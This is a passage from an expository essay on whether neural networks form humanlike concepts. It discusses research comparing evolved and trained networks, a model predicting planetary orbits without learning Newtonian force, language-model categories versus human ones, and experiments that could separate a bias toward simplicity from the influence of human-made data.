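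Akarsh Kumar and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose which pictures to "breed" into new ones. They trained the other by the standard method to reproduce the finished picture. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder skull network could open and close the mouth, while similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that made little sense.

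This is a clear example of two learners with the same output and very different parts, but we can't tell from it why the parts differ. Human visitors had chosen the intermediate pictures, and the Picbreeder networks had started small and grown gradually. Either could explain the networks' tidier structure.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) report a similar gap in a case where the laws are known. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict them accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The network seems to have learned rules that worked for the orbits without forming the concept of force that physicists use to explain them.

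### Comparing categories

Chen Shani, Dan Jurafsky, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv compared language models with people in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025). They used psychological studies from the 1970s in which people had judged 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. The researchers then grouped each model's internal codes for the same items.

The models' groups matched the human categories much better than chance. Some fairly small models did as well as far larger ones, so size alone did not explain the match. The models did worse on the structure within a category. People think a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, but the models' codes reflected such judgments only weakly.

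The researchers also scored both sets of categories on how well they traded off compression against loss of detail, a measure related to the information bottleneck used in the work on colour words. The models' categories scored better than people's. If efficient compression were the only thing that shaped human categories, we would expect people's to score at least as well.

One explanation is that people's categories serve purposes that the score leaves out, such as acting, explaining and talking to one another. The score is a loss function, so "less efficient" here means less efficient at the task the researchers chose to measure. Another explanation is that people are simply less efficient, perhaps because they keep old categories out of habit. The comparison can't distinguish between the two.

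### Simplicity or human data?

A language model learns from text in which people have already sorted the world into categories such as birds and furniture. If the model ends up with those categories, we can't tell whether an efficient learner would have found them without that help. Even unlabeled photographs raise this problem, though less obviously. People photograph things they care about and usually put them near the middle of the frame, so a collection of photographs contains a good deal of information about what people count as an object.

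Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement in these comparisons. The weak match on which birds are typical is striking because the models had read so much human writing about birds. We would expect the good match on broad categories whether or not efficiency contributed to it.

Experiments without human-made data avoid this problem. Mingard's untrained networks had not been trained on any data, so their bias toward simple functions must come from the networks' design and the way their weights were drawn. The programs of Grau-Moya and colleagues, the simulated orbits and the cellular automata in the epiplexity experiments all came from known rules. Such experiments can isolate the effects of simplicity and limited computing. So far, they have produced results about functions, predictions and code lengths, but very little about everyday concepts, because none of them included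 everyday objects such as cups.

Another useful approach, used with the repainted photographs, is to keep the network fixed and change the data. A fuller experiment would also vary the pressure toward short descriptions. Researchers could train one group of networks on photographs taken by people and another on video from fixed cameras that nobody had aimed at anything in particular. Within each group, some networks would have much less memory or computing than others. If tighter limits made the networks' categories more like human ones in both groups, that would be good evidence that efficiency helps explain the match. If only the networks trained on people's photographs had humanlike categories, whatever their limits, the match would come mostly from the data.

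Even the fixed cameras would not remove human influence completely if they were in kitchens. People make cups that are easy to pick up, physically separate from their surroundings and similar to each other, so a learner may find the concept of a cup partly because of how people design cups. Video of a forest or a riverbed would avoid this, and researchers could test whether the networks learned to track stones, animals and branches as separate things. But training only on such video would not show whether a learner could find the concept of a cup.
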